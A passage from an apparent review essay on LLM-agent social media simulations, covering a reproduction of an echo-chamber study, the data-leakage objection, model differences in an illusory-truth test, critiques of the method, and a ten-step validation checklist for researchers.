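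The persona deletions by Michailidis and colleagues can be read in two ways. A persona without its list of loves and hates could be a different, less partisan person. The finding that segregation depends on partisan sentences would then mean that the segregation result holds only for committed partisans. Alternatively, both versions could describe the same survey respondent, which would make segregation sensitive to implementation. We can't tell from the card which reading is right, but evidence about the respondents favours the second, because the gap in party feelings matched the survey only after the lists were removed.

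### Rebuilding somebody else's echo chamber

Repeating a simulation is difficult if its parts are mixed together in one program. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that describes the environment, agents, simulation engine and evaluation separately, so that researchers can swap one and keep the rest. The paper tries the format on a study by Chenxi Wang and colleagues, in which agents in a network exchange opinions and form echo chambers.

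In networks with a few highly connected hubs, the rebuilt simulation came close to the original:

| Change over the run | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | +0.584 | +0.590 |
| Correlation between neighbours' opinions | +0.670 | +0.579 |
| Disagreement between neighbours | −0.471 | −0.362 |

The last two changes are 14% and 23% smaller than in the original, and the match was worse in networks without such hubs. Sarangi and colleagues call the result a qualitative reproduction.

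They then varied one part at a time. The echo chamber still formed on a Twitter-like platform with posts, reposts, replies and likes, where polarisation ended at 2.990 and the correlation between neighbours at 0.411. When agents could no longer see their own earlier opinions, polarisation fell to 2.695 and opinions became more than twice as volatile. A simpler memory system cut the correlation to 0.193. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, made the correlation negative (−0.110), so neighbours no longer agreed more than expected by chance.

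Memory mattered here but not in the experiment by Ferrara and colleagues, probably because their agents had fixed opinions. Remembering past opinions helps keep an agent steady only if its opinions can change. The personas on the minimal platform are also fixed, so the effect of model choice is a bigger concern for it than the effect of memory. However, the platform kept its patterns with several models, including a small one.

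A second experiment shows how a design choice can hide an effect. Sarangi and colleagues tested whether agents are more active with a recommender than with a chronological feed. With at most 12 actions per turn there was no meaningful difference, because agents always came close to the limit. With a limit of 20, they averaged 16.9 actions under the recommender and 15.6 under the chronological feed. Prompting the agents to behave more realistically then cut activity to about two actions and shrank or removed the difference. The minimal platform has the same ceiling, so no feed could have made its agents more active.

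### Could the model be repeating what it has read?

Language models are trained on a great deal of social science, including studies of homophily and of networks in which the popular become more popular, so they may reproduce published findings from their training data, a problem known as data leakage. In 2025 Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg raised this objection to a study by Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli, in which pairs of agents had to pick the same name for something and whole populations settled on a shared name without central instruction. Barrie and Törnberg argued that the models recognised a well-known coordination game and reproduced its known outcome.

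In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues agree that contamination is an important problem, which they had already named as a possible limitation, but maintain that it doesn't explain their main results.

The objection applies to some patterns more than others. No single agent can produce attention inequality, even if the model's training data describes it. The objection is stronger for homophily, which can arise within a single decision. A model trained on text saying that Democrats avoid Republicans can reproduce that behavior whenever it plays a Democrat.

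In Papachristou and Yuan's experiment, the models chose friends by favourite colour. This is some evidence that they weren't just repeating known facts about people, since people are hardly known to choose friends this way. But a model could have learned the general rule that similar people become friends and applied it to whatever traits it was given.

Language models know about people only from text, which includes researchers' descriptions of known patterns. A simulation that reproduces one of these patterns therefore adds no independent evidence for it. Known patterns are the most common test for a language model, but also the weakest. Better tests use material that the model can't have read. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, for example, uses 100 statements that are not available online.

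That experiment tested for a well-documented human bias, the tendency to find a claim truer after seeing it repeatedly. Agents scrolled through five feeds of four posts each, with one statement repeated in every feed, and then rated that statement and three new ones. The results differed across the four models. Gemma-3-4b rated repeated statements as truer, as people do. Qwen2.5-7B rated them higher on every scale, including interest and importance. Repetition had no effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings, while Llama-3.1-8B rated repeated statements slightly truer but lower on other scales. A simulation of how rumours spread could therefore produce different results with each model, even if all four reproduced the same familiar network.

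### Defenders and critics of the method

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues made the best-known case for the method in 2025. They argued that researchers can already use simulated people for pilot and exploratory studies, and may soon use them more widely if they solve five tractable problems: too little diversity, bias, a tendency to please the user, nonhuman ways of reaching an answer, and poor performance in new situations.

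Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, take Anthis and colleagues to mean that sufficiently human-like agents would produce a realistic society without much attention to the environment. Anthis and colleagues may not have meant to go that far, since they write mainly about simulating research subjects. Li and Tao reply that even perfect agents would give misleading results on an unrealistic platform. In their view, a simulation is well defined only once its makers have stated who exists and what they know at the start, who sees what, who acts when, and how actions change the environment. On the minimal platform, the make-up of the feed and the random draw of agents are two of these details.

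Results from the minimal platform partly support both sides, because its attention inequality depends heavily on the feed and its segregation depends heavily on the personas. A better platform would therefore help with attention inequality, and better agents would help with segregation.

Li and Tao want researchers to test whether a simulation responds to the changes that should affect it and ignores the rest. They propose removing mechanisms one at a time and adding negative controls, which are changes that should have no effect, such as rewording a prompt. Researchers would report the full spread of results rather than a few selected runs. Maximilian Puelma Touzel and colleagues (2026) also see a gap in validation and call for shared evaluation protocols for the field.

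The objection by Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2026), in *Too human to model*, goes deeper, because better agents would not remove it. They imagine rebuilding the Bass model of how new products spread, in which the share of people who adopt a product in a given year is

$$f(t) = \left[p + q\,F(t)\right]\left[1 - F(t)\right]$$

Here *F* is the share of people who have already adopted, *p* is the influence of advertising and *q* is the influence of other people. With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1% of people adopt per year at the start and about 4% per year once half have adopted. Changing *q* shows how word of mouth affects adoption.

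In the imagined version, agents talk about the product instead. The makers have to decide how one conversation can represent a year, keep the agents from chatting about the weather, add rules so that they reach a decision, and let them change their minds while staying in character. The makers end up with thousands of pages of dialogue and a curve, but no single setting that explains its shape. Zeng and colleagues therefore rate language-model agents as a weak choice for explaining how something happens and a moderate one for describing it. They recommend such agents for work in which language is the subject, such as negotiation, role play in teaching and the study of arguments.

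Some of these difficulties are smaller on a simulated platform. Looking at a feed and reposting something takes a person seconds, so a step in the simulation corresponds to a recognisable act, and a conversation doesn't have to represent a year. But the simulation still lacks clear settings. Deleting a sentence from a persona is a crude substitute for lowering *q*, because nobody knows how much the sentence affected the persona's behaviour. Taillandier and colleagues suggest using language models inside established agent-based platforms, alongside ordinary rules. This compromise would keep some of the settings visible.

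Anthis and colleagues defend exploratory use, which most of the critics would accept with modest checks. The two sides disagree about whether simulations can support claims about causes and policies. The critics have the better case there for now, because a bullet list or a change of model can change the results so much.

### Tests in order, and what each one allows a researcher to claim

None of the following tests requires fitting a model to measured data. Each is worth running only if the simulation has passed the ones before it, and researchers should decide what counts as passing before they start.

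1. **Compare with chance.** Calculate what random ties and reposts would give for the same group sizes and the same number of actions. A simulation that differs clearly from this can claim that its pattern is real and not a by-product of the measure.
2. **Repeat the run.** Use at least ten runs and draw new personas for some of them. This allows the claim that the set-up produces the pattern reliably, instead of once or for one lucky group of agents.
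3. **Reword the prompts.** Write the same persona as prose, list and table, and change the order of its sentences. A stable result depends on what the persona contains, and the researcher can say so.
4. **Change the model, and repeat the rewording with each one.** Only then does the claim extend from one product to language-model agents more generally, and even then only to the models tested.
5. **Remove one part at a time, with negative controls.** If the pattern disappears with the part and survives the irrelevant changes, the part helps to cause the pattern in the simulation. Removing parts in combination guards against two that can replace each other.
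6. **Take away what the model may have read.** Replace Democrats and Republicans with invented parties and invented positions. If segregation survives, the researcher can claim that it doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of American politics. If it doesn't, the simulation may still describe Americans, but it can't serve as independent evidence about them.
7. **Run a rule-based rival.** If fixed odds for reposting and following give the same result, the claim can be only that such odds are sufficient. If they don't, the researcher can claim that the agents' reading of the posts matters.
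8. **Test single decisions against people.** Give agents the choice that Mosleh and colleagues gave Twitter users and see whether they favour their own party about threefold. A match supports the claim that the agents make this particular decision as politically active people do.
9. **Check patterns that played no part in building the model.** Reposts that are more segregated than follows would be a good start. Matching several such patterns together makes the mechanism a serious candidate for what happens on real platforms, although another mechanism may still match them too.
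10. **Predict a field experiment.** Apply the same change to a grown network, write down the expected direction, and compare it with what happened to people, ideally in an experiment that the model can't have read about. Success allows a claim about the direction in which this kind of change would move real users. A claim about the size of the effect still needs calibration, and then a further experiment that played no part in it.
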